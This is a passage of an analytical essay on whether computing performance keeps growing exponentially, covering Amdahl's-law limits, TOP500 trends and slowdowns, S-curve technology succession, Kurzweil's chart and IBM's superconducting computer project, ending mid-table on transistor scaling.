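János Végh, a Hungarian researcher, considers Gustafson's version of Amdahl's law a misreading. In *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, he applied Amdahl's law to whole supercomputers and predicted that Linpack scores would flatten near 0.35 exaflops. He counted everything that keeps processors waiting as serial. For example, the operating system needs about 20,000 clock cycles to start and end parallel work. A signal takes about a microsecond to cross a large machine and return, and one processor has to contact the others one at a time.

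These delays are hard to add up directly, so Végh inferred their total from the TOP500 list. By Amdahl's formula, a machine with N cores reaches a fraction

E = 1 / (Ns + 1 − s)

of its theoretical peak. The list supplies E and N, which leaves s as the only unknown. For Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that led the list from 2016 to 2018, s was about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Végh took the ten fastest machines of November 2018 and increased the number of cores on paper, while holding s and the speed of each core constant. As N grows, the score approaches the speed of one core divided by s. TaihuLight's cores had a peak of about 12 gigaflops each, which gives a ceiling of 0.4 exaflops, close to Végh's figure.

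The same calculation for LineShine shows what went wrong:

| | TaihuLight | LineShine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cores | 10.6 million | 13.8 million |
| Peak per core | 12 gigaflops | 198 gigaflops |
| Serial share s | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Ceiling by Végh's method | 0.4 exaflops | 11 exaflops |

Builders got past 0.35 exaflops without breaking Amdahl's law. They raised the limit by making each core do about 17 times as much work and reducing the serial share. LineShine's 11 exaflops is no more reliable as a forecast, because the next machine will have different values again. Végh also calculated a higher limit of just under 10 exaflops, which no machine has tested yet, by assuming 100-gigaflop cores and very favourable values for everything else.

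In the later paper, which uses data up to November 2021, Végh wrote that there was "no sign of life" from the planned American exaflop machines Frontier and Aurora. He concluded that supercomputer development was "out of steam" and suggested that at most about 10 million cores might be able to work together on Linpack. Frontier passed one exaflop in 2022, and LineShine runs almost 14 million cores at 80 percent of their peak.

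Végh was right that the serial share has to shrink about as fast as the number of processors grows, or efficiency collapses. *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017) lists the NCUBE/2, an early machine with 1,024 processors that reached only 12 percent of its peak on a linear-equations test. Its serial share works out at 0.7 percent, about 400,000 times LineShine's. Some of the improvement since then came from better networks and better ways of grouping processors, and some came from running larger problems. TaihuLight's Linpack run lasted 3.7 hours, so a few seconds of start-up hardly affected the score.

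Programs perform much worse when their processors have to communicate more. In the HPCG test, processors have to exchange results in every round of the calculation. Végh expected this kind of work to stay below 0.01 exaflops, and LineShine reaches only about twice that.

### What the switch cost

A faster clock sped up every program without changes to its code. Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be split into parts that run at the same time and a programmer has written it that way. Performance growth has slowed sharply for programs that run on one core.

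Hennessy and Patterson's textbook puts the growth of computer performance at about 25 percent a year during the first 25 years of electronic computers and roughly 35 percent after microprocessors arrived in the late 1970s. From 1986 to about 2002, single-processor performance rose by around 50 percent a year. The OpenPOWER Foundation's slides give about 10 percent a year for 2011 to 2015 and about 3 percent since then. *A look back at single threaded CPU performance* reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted 19 percent a year for the multicore era but found that the actual rate was closer to 5 percent.

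| Period | Growth per year | Years per thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 25 years of electronic computers | 25% | 31 |
| From the late 1970s | 35% | 23 |
| 1986 to about 2002 | 50% | 17 |
| 2011 to 2015 | 10% | 72 |
| After 2015 | 3% | 234 |

Faster clocks supplied about three-quarters of the earlier growth in single-core performance, since total growth of 50 percent a year corresponds to a g of 0.41 and the clock's 37 percent corresponds to 0.32. If the other mechanisms had continued at their old rate after clock speeds stalled, single-core performance would have kept growing by roughly 9 percent a year. Growth was close to that from 2011 to 2015, but instead of holding steady it then fell to a third of its 2011 to 2015 rate. Gains from better core designs, the main mechanism left, were evidently running out as well.

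The slower growth in single-core speed also affects programs that use many cores, because their serial parts still run on one core. For a fixed task, Amdahl's law caps a program's speed at a multiple of single-core speed, so the cap also now rises by only about 3 percent a year, no matter how many processors the computer has.

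## The record from the teraflop to the exaflop

The TOP500's Linpack results are the longest consistent record for checking whether computing performance keeps growing exponentially when individual sources of improvement slow down. They cover two successive thousandfold increases, from a teraflop to a petaflop and from a petaflop to an exaflop. Clock speeds levelled off a few years before the first increase ended, so the second came entirely after that. Linpack divides well among many processors, so it benefits more from extra cores than most programs do.

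### Two thousandfold increases

ASCI Red, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first teraflop system on the TOP500 list in June 1997, scoring 1.068 teraflops. IBM's Roadrunner reached 1.026 petaflops in June 2008. Frontier, the first exaflop machine on the list, debuted in May 2022 at 1.1 exaflops, according to *Exascale Reflections* (Kothe, 2023). LineShine followed in June 2026.

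| From | To | Years | Growth per year | Years per thousandfold at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASCI Red, 1.068 teraflops | Roadrunner, 1.026 petaflops | 11 | 87% | 11 |
| Roadrunner, 1.026 petaflops | Frontier, 1.1 exaflops | 14 | 65% | 14 |
| Frontier, 1.1 exaflops | LineShine, 2.198 exaflops | 4 | 19% | 40 |

China probably reached an exaflop first. Inside Quantum Technology's *2021 Gordon Bell Prize goes to Chinese researchers’ exascale-powered quantum supremacy challenge* describes a Sunway exascale system, usually called OceanLight, that became partly public in November 2021. Its owners did not submit it to the list, but counting it would shorten the second interval to about 13 years and raise the growth rate to about 70 percent a year.

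The first two rows allow a test of the argument. ASCI Red's processors ran at 200 megahertz and Roadrunner's main processors at 3.2 gigahertz, so faster clocks supplied a factor of 16, or 40 percent of the rise in ln P. If clock speeds had stopped rising in 2008 while everything else kept improving at its old rate, the next thousandfold increase would have taken 11 / (1 − 0.40), or about 18 years, and the exaflop would have arrived around the end of 2026.

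The exaflop arrived more than four years earlier because other mechanisms sped up. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, found that the machine's total clock cycles per second rose a little more than 14-fold between Roadrunner and Frontier. The remaining factor of roughly 75 came from doing more operations in each cycle, which graphics processors made possible. The premise that the other mechanisms keep improving at their old rates was therefore wrong for this period, but they improved faster than it assumed, which supports the argument.

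Linpack scores also tracked the speed of real scientific programs fairly well, at least in the earlier years. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, compared top Linpack scores with the speeds of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high performance on real problems. From 1993 to 2014 the winners' speed grew by 85 percent a year and the top Linpack score by 89 percent. The winners ran at about half the top Linpack score on average, and the ratio changed little over time.

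Memory capacity grew more slowly than computing speed. The American defence research agency DARPA wanted a machine a thousand times as capable as a petaflop system in every respect, including memory and network speed. By Kogge and Dally's comparison, memory capacity per FLOP/s fell more than tenfold after 2008, so Frontier has at most about 100 times Roadrunner's memory. Programs limited by memory have therefore not yet had a thousandfold increase since 2008.

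### The breaks of 2008 and 2013

The score of the slowest machine on the list, number 500, and the total of all 500 scores grow more smoothly than the top score. Growth in both measures slowed, in one five years after the other.

Strohmaier and colleagues found that the performance of the first and 500th systems, and the average performance, all grew by 91 percent a year until 2008. After that, the 500th system's performance grew by only 55 percent a year. The average kept growing at the old rate until 2013 and then slowed in a similar way. Performance used to increase roughly a thousandfold in 11 years, but at the new rate it would increase only about a hundredfold.

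To find the cause, they split performance into the number of processors in a machine and the performance of each one. They used only new systems without graphics processors or other special hardware.

| Yearly growth | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance per processor | 45% | 45% |
| Number of processors | 29% | 7% |
| Product of the two | 87% | 55% |

The products closely match the measured growth of 91 and 55 percent, so the argument's arithmetic holds for these systems. Surprisingly, the first row shows that growth in performance per processor did not slow, because extra cores on each chip made up for the stalled clock. Overall growth slowed because the number of processors per machine grew more slowly.

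The later slowdown is visible in the total. It rose from 1.17 teraflops in June 1993 to 223 petaflops in June 2013, or 84 percent a year. Erich Strohmaier told Data Center Knowledge that the total grew about 80 percent a year before 2013 and has grown about 40 percent a year since. He described the growth since then as exponential again, but slower. At 40 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes 20.5 years, compared with just under 12 at 80 percent.

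The slowdown was not visible in the data of June 2013. The total had grown by 81 percent in the previous twelve months, and The Register's *Top500* (2013) projected that it would reach an exaflop in about two years, but it took five. By November 2026 the total was 19.57 exaflops, whereas growth of 80 percent a year from 2013 would have brought it to nearly 600.

### Why growth slowed

The slowdown continued after the economy recovered from the recession that began in late 2007. Some had at first suspected that the recession was the cause, since governments and companies cut their spending. Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling, and at a conference in 2019 he explained why its effect took five years to reach the top of the list (The Next Platform, 2019).

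Many of the smaller machines belong to commercial buyers, who care most about performance per dollar. When new processors stopped offering the usual gains, these buyers postponed purchases or bought less performance for the same money, and number 500 fell below its trend almost at once. National laboratories have fairly stable yearly budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and buy a proportionally bigger machine. Because large machines dominate the total, this hid the slowdown until about 2013, when the laboratories could not wait any longer between purchases. The Next Platform added that the switch to graphics processors may have filled part of the gap, but that the switch can happen only once per machine.

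This explanation is hard to reconcile with Strohmaier's own 2015 analysis, in which growth in performance per processor had not slowed. Both could be true if the end of Dennard scaling made each additional processor harder to afford, for instance by increasing the electricity and cooling it needed. That seems broadly plausible to me, but I can't test it with the list, which has no prices and lacks power figures for about half its entries.

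Owners also began to keep their machines longer. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, reported that the average time a system spends on the list had tripled since 2008. Longer service lives can explain a lasting slowdown only if they keep getting longer. If the average age of machines on the list rises by a year and then stops rising, total performance falls one year behind and then grows as fast as before. At 40 percent annual growth, it stays 29 percent lower than it would have been.

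Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems on each list were new, enough to replace the whole list in 16 months, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. By the end of the 2010s the number had fallen to 40 to 50, according to Konyukhov and Moskovsky's *Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing* (2025).

Budgets were the other constraint. Feldman noted that a centre that outgrows its power supply has to build a new facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. In 2012, analysts at Hyperion forecast that sales of supercomputer servers would grow by 7.3 percent a year, but by 2017 they had lowered their forecast to 5.8 percent. A customer whose budget grows that slowly can't add 29 percent more processors every year unless processors get much cheaper.

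### Forecasting the exaflop

Extending the trend in a straight line had worked well before 2008. In 1997, when ASCI Red was the only teraflop machine on the list, TOP500 co-founder Hans Meuer predicted that every system on it would exceed a teraflop by 2005. HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008) quotes him as feeling uneasy about forecasting eight years ahead, but the prediction came true in June 2005. The same method gave November 2008 as the date for the first petaflop machine, and Roadrunner reached a petaflop five months earlier.

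The trend line pointed to an exaflop system in 2018. In 2008, DARPA asked whether one was possible by 2015. Al Geist, a supercomputing researcher at Oak Ridge, recalls serious concern in 2009 that exascale systems might not be possible at all, because of power, hardware faults, the need for billion-way parallelism and the cost of moving data. In 2012, insideHPC's *The Exascale Timeframe* reported that industry leaders had moved their target to 2020 and that most considered 2022 more realistic, which was the year a system first reached an exaflop.

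Horst Simon, a TOP500 editor and then deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, bet against the trend line in 2010, staking $1,000 that no exascale machine would exist by 2019, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, took the other side, and they doubled the stakes in June 2011. Simon's reasons at that point were largely budgetary. "Everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it," he said.

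In May 2013, a month before the total began to slow, he made a broader case in TOP500's interview *No Exascale for You!*. He argued that Moore's law and growing parallelism had made the first teraflop machine easy to predict, but that a change of technology would now disrupt simple extrapolation. It wasn't clear which of three competing processor designs would win, and a laboratory that chose the wrong one would force its users to rewrite their programs. Moving data would take more energy than calculating, and buildings and power supplies would not scale as the machines did.

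The deadline was November 2019. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* reported that all 500 machines on that month's list totalled 1.66 exaflops. The fastest had less than a tenth of that, so Simon clearly won. JUPITER, a machine at Lippert's own centre, reached 1.000 exaflops in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

Simon was right about the date, but one of his main reasons was wrong. He thought the recent gains in energy efficiency were a one-time effect of switching to new kinds of processor, and said "we're maxed out." He said the most efficient system needed one to two megawatts per petaflop, so an exaflop would take one to two gigawatts. Frontier needs about 0.02 megawatts per petaflop. Simon's starting figure was also too high. In Konyukhov and Moskovsky's data for June 2013, the typical machine at the very top of the list needed about 0.5 megawatts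 per petaflop. Efficiency still improved about 24-fold from that level in nine years.

Engineers could have built an exaflop machine in 2018. Kogge and Dally calculate that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit, the American system that led the list that year, would have sustained an exaflop at about 67 megawatts. The trend line had roughly predicted what engineers could build, but nobody was willing to pay for a machine of that size and power consumption.

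### The lists of 2026

By TOP500's count, the list's total performance rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflops in the six months to June 2026. This looked like a recovery, but one machine, LineShine, accounted for almost 60 percent of the increase. It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. Simon had been willing to bet that all of the top ten would use accelerators by 2015, but LineShine runs entirely on conventional processors.

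The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever by a wide margin, according to TOP500 (2026). At that pace, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. The list's total performance rose by 4.4 percent in six months to 19.57 exaflops, and the performance of the 500th-ranked system rose by 7.3 percent to 2.857 petaflops, as reported in ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The fastest new system, South Korea's HANGANG, reached 343 petaflops and ranked twelfth.

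One weak list is poor evidence of a lasting decline. In November 2020, TOP500 (2020) also reported the fewest new entries up to that time and described a flattening growth curve. Over the next six years, the list's total performance grew eightfold.

The list may also be missing many AI machines. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record low to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware. Most of their owners don't submit Linpack results. *Exponential Technologies* (Simon, 2025) also names the lack of data on large cloud companies and "AI factories" as a problem for measuring progress. AI machines that do appear can seem less powerful than they are, because the list ranks them by double-precision performance. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia chips, ranked 21st in June 2026 with 135 petaflops in double precision.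 On the version of Linpack that permits lower precision, it was 24 times as fast and came seventh.

China's participation has changed even more, falling from 227 systems on the November 2019 list to 18 on the November 2026 list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Many of the 227 were of doubtful value as supercomputers because, as The Next Platform complained, internet companies had run Linpack on separate parts of their clusters to collect more entries. But Chinese national laboratories also stopped submitting their largest machines, which would have ranked near the top.

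### A lower constant rate or a falling one

Splitting the years since the slowdown in two gives a different answer for each measure:

| Yearly growth | Before the slowdown | From the slowdown to November 2020 | November 2020 to November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading machine | 94% (1993–2013) | 41% (from 2013) | 31% |
| All 500 together | 84% (1993–2013) | 38% (from 2013) | 42% |
| Number 500 | 91% (1993–2008) | 47% (from 2015) | 14% |

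Growth in the leading machine's performance has slowed further, but the record rises in such large steps that a few years of data say little about the trend. Growth since Frontier is 19 percent a year. Measured from Fugaku, the previous leader, it is 31 percent, though the starting date is only a year and a half earlier. A single 5-exaflop machine in June 2027 would raise the rate since Frontier to 35 percent. Konyukhov and Moskovsky fitted a straight line to the top scores from 2013 to 2022, with growth of 47 percent a year. Extended to November 2026, the line reaches 3.7 exaflops, which exceeds LineShine's 2.2 by about the performance of one large machine.

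Growth at number 500 has clearly kept slowing. Konyukhov and Moskovsky found that a straight line no longer described it well and fitted a bending curve instead. Even that curve gives 3.3 petaflops for November 2026, which is about 15 percent too high. The curve is of little use for long-run forecasts because it peaks around 2030 and then falls.

But the speed of number 500 depends heavily on how many new machines people submit. If 100 fast systems join the list, the machine previously ranked 400th becomes number 500, as happened in November 2019. In June 2026, number 500 had previously ranked 475th. When few new machines join, the speed of number 500 hardly rises, however fast they are. Its growth of 14 percent a year therefore reflects the withdrawal of Chinese entries and the shift to AI data centres as well as any slowdown in technology.

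The total is the best of the three measures for this question, and it has not slowed since 2013. Even without LineShine, it would have grown by 39 percent a year after 2020. The record does not fit a halving of g every ten years, which would have cut growth from 38 percent in the first period to about 22 percent in the second and left the total at around 8 exaflops today instead of almost 20. The gentler decline that Zhang proposed, with g falling as 1/ln t, would have lowered growth only from 38 to 37 percent, far too little to detect in 13 years of data.

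The total is also an imperfect measure, because the five exaflop machines now supply 38 percent of it. A few governments paid for those machines, and if several years passed before the next such purchases, the total would grow more slowly even if chips kept improving at the same pace.

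## Whether a new technology can be counted on to take over

Computing performance kept growing after clock speeds stalled because computer builders turned to multicore chips and then to graphics processors. A strong form of the argument is that such shifts will keep happening, because each technology follows an S-curve but engineers start on the next one before the current one flattens. Overall performance would then keep growing exponentially. If this is right, people can predict continued growth without knowing what the next technology will be.

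### A chain of S-curves

The logistic curve follows from one assumption about growth. Let N be the performance a technology has reached, K its ceiling and r its growth rate when it is new. Suppose that N improves in proportion both to its present level and to the share of the room for improvement that is left:

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Dividing by N(1 − N/K) and splitting the result into two fractions gives

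(1/N + 1/(K − N)) dN = r dt

Integrating both sides gives ln(N/(K − N)) = r(t − t₀), where t₀ is the time at which N reaches half its ceiling. Solving for N gives

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

With r = 0.6, a new technology at first improves by 82 percent a year. The rate falls to 35 percent a year at the midpoint and to 3 percent five years later.

Now suppose that a new technology reaches its midpoint every D years and that each ceiling is m times the one before. Adding up the curves gives a total that rises by a factor of m every D years, so the average growth rate is

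g = ln m / D

The speed at which each technology improves when it is new, r, affects how smooth the total looks but not its average growth rate. If ceilings rise a thousandfold every 20 years, average growth is 41 percent a year. But with r = 0.6, growth swings between about 9 and 76 percent, and it stays below 20 percent for more than five years out of every 20. A lull of that length is normal even if the next technology is on its way, and on a chart it looks much like the end of growth.

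The average stays constant only if the ceilings and arrival times keep to the pattern:

| Successive technologies | First interval | Second interval | Third interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling rises 1,000-fold every 20 years | 41% a year | 41% | 41% |
| Ceiling rises 1,000-fold, then 300-fold, then 100-fold, every 20 years | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Ceiling rises 1,000-fold after 20, then 30, then 40 years | 41% | 26% | 19% |

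A smaller jump might follow a shorter wait, which would keep the rate steady, but there is no reason to expect this. A single delay does less harm than a series of lengthening waits. If one technology arrives ten years late and every later one is delayed by the same ten years, growth returns to 41 percent a year, but performance stays at about 1/32 of what it would have been.

### Kurzweil's five technologies

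In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case that computing follows such a chain. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept growing through all four changes. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, possibly made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

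Because the chart shows speed per dollar, nobody could raise the curve just by building a bigger machine. In his contribution to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil describes how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain a vacuum. The transistors that replaced them don't need one, so they could keep shrinking.

Kurzweil also offered a mechanism, in which speed per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing available. This feedback produces exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. But his equations contain no ceilings or S-curves. They describe what happens if a new technology always arrives in time to replace the old one, without explaining why it would.

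Kurzweil's chart rises by about 14 orders of magnitude in 100 years, which is 46.5 doublings, or one every 2.15 years on average. The chart is sometimes said to show a doubling every 1.3 years, but that rate would have produced 23 orders of magnitude. The 1.3-year rate fits the fastest computers between 1965 and 2015 much better, since they gained about 12 orders of magnitude.

The average also hides a large change in the rate, as Kurzweil himself stressed. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years up to 1966 and one year by the end of the century. The formula he fitted to the data implies the following:

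| Year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 18% | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 78% | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 114% | 0.9 years |

The last row is a forecast, and growth has fallen well short of it. Epoch AI estimates growth of 49 percent a year for the AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when new chip types and cloud computing were included, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. So new kinds of chip did take over, but they did not maintain the old rate of improvement, let alone the rising rate Kurzweil expected.

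The economist William Nordhaus measured the same history differently, but his record agrees fairly well with Kurzweil's after 1940. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) put growth in computer power at 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, and Kurzweil's formula gives about 50 percent for nearly the same years. This agreement is good evidence for the chain of technologies, since it covers six decades and the move from relays to tubes to transistors to chips.

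Nordhaus and Kurzweil disagree about the period before 1940. Nordhaus found an improvement of perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies a factor of about 6,000 between 1900 and 1940 alone. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus again reported a major break in the trend around the war. If he is right, exponential growth at anything like the modern rate began with electronic computers, and the two earliest technologies on Kurzweil's chart provide little evidence about whether silicon will have a successor.

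### Jumping at three levels

When a company does this deliberately, business strategists call it technology jumping. The company stays with one technology until its S-curve is about to flatten, then moves to a newer one. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, took the arrival of a technology that did a job ten times better as a sign that it was time to switch.

For computing as a whole to keep growing exponentially, the jump to a new technology has to succeed at three levels. The chip needs a new way to do more work. The rest of the system has to keep up, because a faster chip gains little if it waits for memory or overheats. Finally, enough customers have to buy the new systems. By Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so each generation of chips needs a larger market to pay for its factory.

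The chip industry has come close to failing at the third level several times. Ilkka Tuomi writes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the makers of digital clocks and calculators rescued it first, followed by the makers of minicomputers and mainframes, the IBM PC in the mid-1980s, and the internet in the mid-1990s. In the slump of 1984 and 1985, Intel stopped making memory chips, its original business, because the next generation would have required $400 million in new factories and nobody was making money.

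New markets have repeatedly appeared when the chip industry needed them. But they came from inventions outside the industry, so chipmakers could not have planned on them. Tuomi reached the same conclusion and expected growth to slow once chips made up a noticeable part of the economy. AI has since provided another such market, which is far bigger.

### Whether the data show an exponential at all

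Tuomi also argued that the exponential was partly an illusion. The transistor count of Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Then the count jumped, largely because Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip, which took one Celeron processor of 1998 from 7.5 to 19 million transistors within months. The average doubling time from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the Pentium 4 in 2000 was 24.5 months, almost exactly Moore's two years, even though growth was far from regular.

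He also pointed out that whoever draws the chart has to choose a date for each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip first became available in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. A seven-year range of possible dates is wide enough to make many irregular trends look like straight lines.

Tuomi used estimates of quality-adjusted desktop computer prices by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport to conclude that, contrary to popular versions of Moore's law, the cost of computing had never halved every 18 months. However, his conversion from yearly price falls to halving times appears to be wrong. He treats a fall of 41 percent as if the price had been divided by 1.41, which would leave about 71 percent of the old price, but such a fall leaves only 59 percent.

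| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time, Tuomi | Halving time, recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

On the corrected figures, prices in the late 1990s fell slightly faster than they would have under the popular rule. The acceleration also fits Kurzweil's claim that the rate was rising, and his use of speed per dollar avoids the problem of counting transistors. But Tuomi also cites an estimate by the economist Ariel Pakes that quality-adjusted PC prices fell by only about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, which means they halved every 45 months. Both estimates cover much the same machines and years. Nordhaus's estimate of the total improvement since manual computing also varies widely with the standard used, from a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

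Tuomi's evidence therefore seriously weakens the case for a constant rate, but not the case for very fast growth. An increase by a factor of a trillion is too large for any plausible choice of method to reduce it to a plateau.

### What four handovers prove

Kurzweil's case for a sixth technology rests mainly on the four earlier transitions from one technology to the next. If each transition is treated as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 percent. The chance that the next three all succeed is 5/8, or 63 percent, and it keeps falling as more transitions are added, so even this generous assumption makes an indefinite series of successes unlikely.

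The reading is too generous because Kurzweil chose the trials after seeing how they turned out. A chart of famous computers includes only the technologies used to build them. It leaves out technologies that engineers tried and abandoned, as well as fields in which growth ended. Kurzweil would reply that computing isn't an arbitrary field, because better computers help to design their successors. That is reasonable, but this feedback also existed when clock speeds stalled.

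The earlier successors also benefited because other customers had already paid for much of their development. Engineers built the first relay computers from telephone relays. Vacuum tubes came from radio, transistors had a large market in telephones, and graphics processors had one in video games. A technology whose only use is to replace silicon computers has no such customers, so it has to compete with silicon from the start.

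The economist Arnold Kling raised a different objection, that Kurzweil needs the cost of computing to keep falling at the old rate long after chips stop shrinking but gives no reason why new technologies should match that rate. Kling compared this to extrapolating an economic trend through a structural change. In terms of the S-curves, even if a new technology does take over, that shows only that m is greater than 1. It doesn't determine the value of m or how long the wait will be before the next technology.

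One possible reason for a steady rate is that the industry aims for it. If every supplier expects twice as many transistors in two years, each has to deliver its part on time, which helps make the prediction come true. Tuomi doubted that this effect was strong. The speed ratings of Intel's processors stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982, although the expectation had not changed. A target may well help companies coordinate the next step of a technology they all use. It helps less with a successor that nobody has chosen yet, and it can even delay a successor by keeping most of the engineers busy with the old technology.

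### IBM's superconducting computer

IBM tried to develop a replacement for semiconductors before one was needed. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs this attempt, which relied on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. The switch was the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier that a current can cross without resistance under the right conditions. It was very fast and used very little power.

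IBM's superconducting computer project ran from 1964 to 1983, with 100 to 125 staff and more than $20 million a year for research. IBM expected the machine to be at least 10 times as fast as one made from semiconductors, and perhaps 100 times, which met Grove's standard. The physics also looked sound. In 1980 IBM estimated that a semiconductor mainframe running 250 million instructions per second would give off about 20 kilowatts of heat, more than anyone could remove from such densely packed circuits, while a superconducting one would give off less than 10 watts.

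The chips needed liquid helium, which is expensive, and their layers had to survive repeated cooling and warming through about 300 degrees without cracking. The developers also had to move from lead to niobium. The main problem, though, was that silicon chips kept improving. In 1981 a new project leader, J. C. Logue, asked 15 engineers and scientists for advice, and only three recommended continuing. IBM gave the programme two more years and cancelled it in September 1983. Logue later wrote that 125 people could not compete with the thousands around the world who were improving silicon.

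The arithmetic supports his claim. If silicon doubles in performance every two years, it makes up a tenfold disadvantage in less than seven years and a hundredfold one in about 13. IBM's project lasted 19 years without producing a computer for sale.

De Liso and colleagues nevertheless call superconducting computing a "false-failed" innovation, meaning one that gets a second chance under other conditions. Japanese companies later built a working superconducting processor with 24,000 junctions, and the quantum computers of the Canadian company D-Wave use Josephson junctions. De Liso and colleagues also defend IBM's decision as reasonable given what it knew. Heat eventually became the limit IBM had foreseen, but only after decades of further progress in silicon.

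This case is a problem for the strong argument. Silicon was heading for a known limit, the replacement was better in principle, and IBM, one of the world's most profitable companies, funded it for two decades. Exponential growth continued anyway, because silicon had more room to improve than IBM thought. If silicon had reached its limit in 1983, no replacement would have been ready.

### The present candidates

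Most current proposals are ways to get more out of silicon. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, lists three-dimensional structures within the chip, packages that bring logic and memory closer together, and optical links in place of copper wires. He is optimistic about computing systems as a whole, but his industry sources expect transistor density to double over the next ten years rather than every two years.

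New transistors support that estimate. In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of nanosheet transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides and so controls leakage better. The company advertises about 15 percent more density than in its generation of roughly two years earlier, a rate at which density doubles every ten years. The energy gain is larger, at 25 to 30 percent less power for the same speed. This raises operations per watt by 15 to 20 percent a year, only about half the recent rate of improvement in AI supercomputers.

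Stacking is most advanced in memory. The first graphics card with stacked memory, in 2015, used four layers of memory chips per stack, and the standard published in 2025 allows 16, which is two doublings in ten years. But stacked memory adds no arithmetic capacity and only reduces the time that processors spend waiting for data. Stacking the processors themselves is harder, because two layers running at full power produce twice as much heat as one under the same surface area.

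Optical links save energy in moving data. In March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts inside the chip package, and said they were 3.5 times as power-efficient as the usual arrangement. If, for illustration, the network took 10 percent of a machine's power, this would free about 7 percent of the total and allow roughly 8 percent more computing in the same building. Optical links may matter more than this because they could let builders connect more chips, but that growth would come from buying the chips.

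None of these looks like the next technology in Kurzweil's sequence, which would have a ceiling hundreds or thousands of times above silicon's and decades of improvement ahead of it. Stacking, optics and better transistors each multiply performance by a modest factor, and engineers have to keep finding more such improvements. They are much more like the ten separate advances on DeBenedictis's list. Kurzweil was right about the third dimension, at least for memory, but seven years after his date for the end of Moore's law, the fastest computers still run on silicon. Quantum computers, which Kressel expects to become practical one day, would speed up particular kinds of problems but would not add to a count of floating-point operations.

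A real successor would have more time than IBM's project did, because silicon is now improving more slowly. If silicon's density now doubles only every ten years, and its performance improved no faster, a rival with a tenfold lead would keep it for 33 years instead of seven. The true figure is lower because designers still have other ways to improve silicon chips. The slowdown also means that there may be a lull before a challenger arrives, which could last much longer than the five years in the example.

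## Whether the mechanisms slow down together

The argument for slower exponential growth depends on the other mechanisms continuing to improve as before when one stalls. That is less likely if they all rely on the same resource. Extra cores, larger caches and specialised circuits are all made of transistors, and for decades smaller transistors made each of them cheaper.

### What the other mechanisms owe to smaller transistors

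A core of a given design needs a fixed number of transistors. When density doubled every two years, so did the number of cores that could fit on a chip of a given size. At the pace TSMC now advertises, that doubling takes ten years. The same applies to caches, the small fast memories next to the cores, and to arithmetic units built for one kind of task. Designers can use the same number of transistors more cleverly, but the number they can fit on a chip now grows more slowly.

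The other benefits of shrinking have weakened too. *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chips, gives estimates for several generations of chip technology, named by a nominal size in nanometres. They imply the following improvements:

| Step | Transistors per area | Transistors per dollar | Reduction in power | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 7 nm | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 7 to 5 nm | 1.8× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
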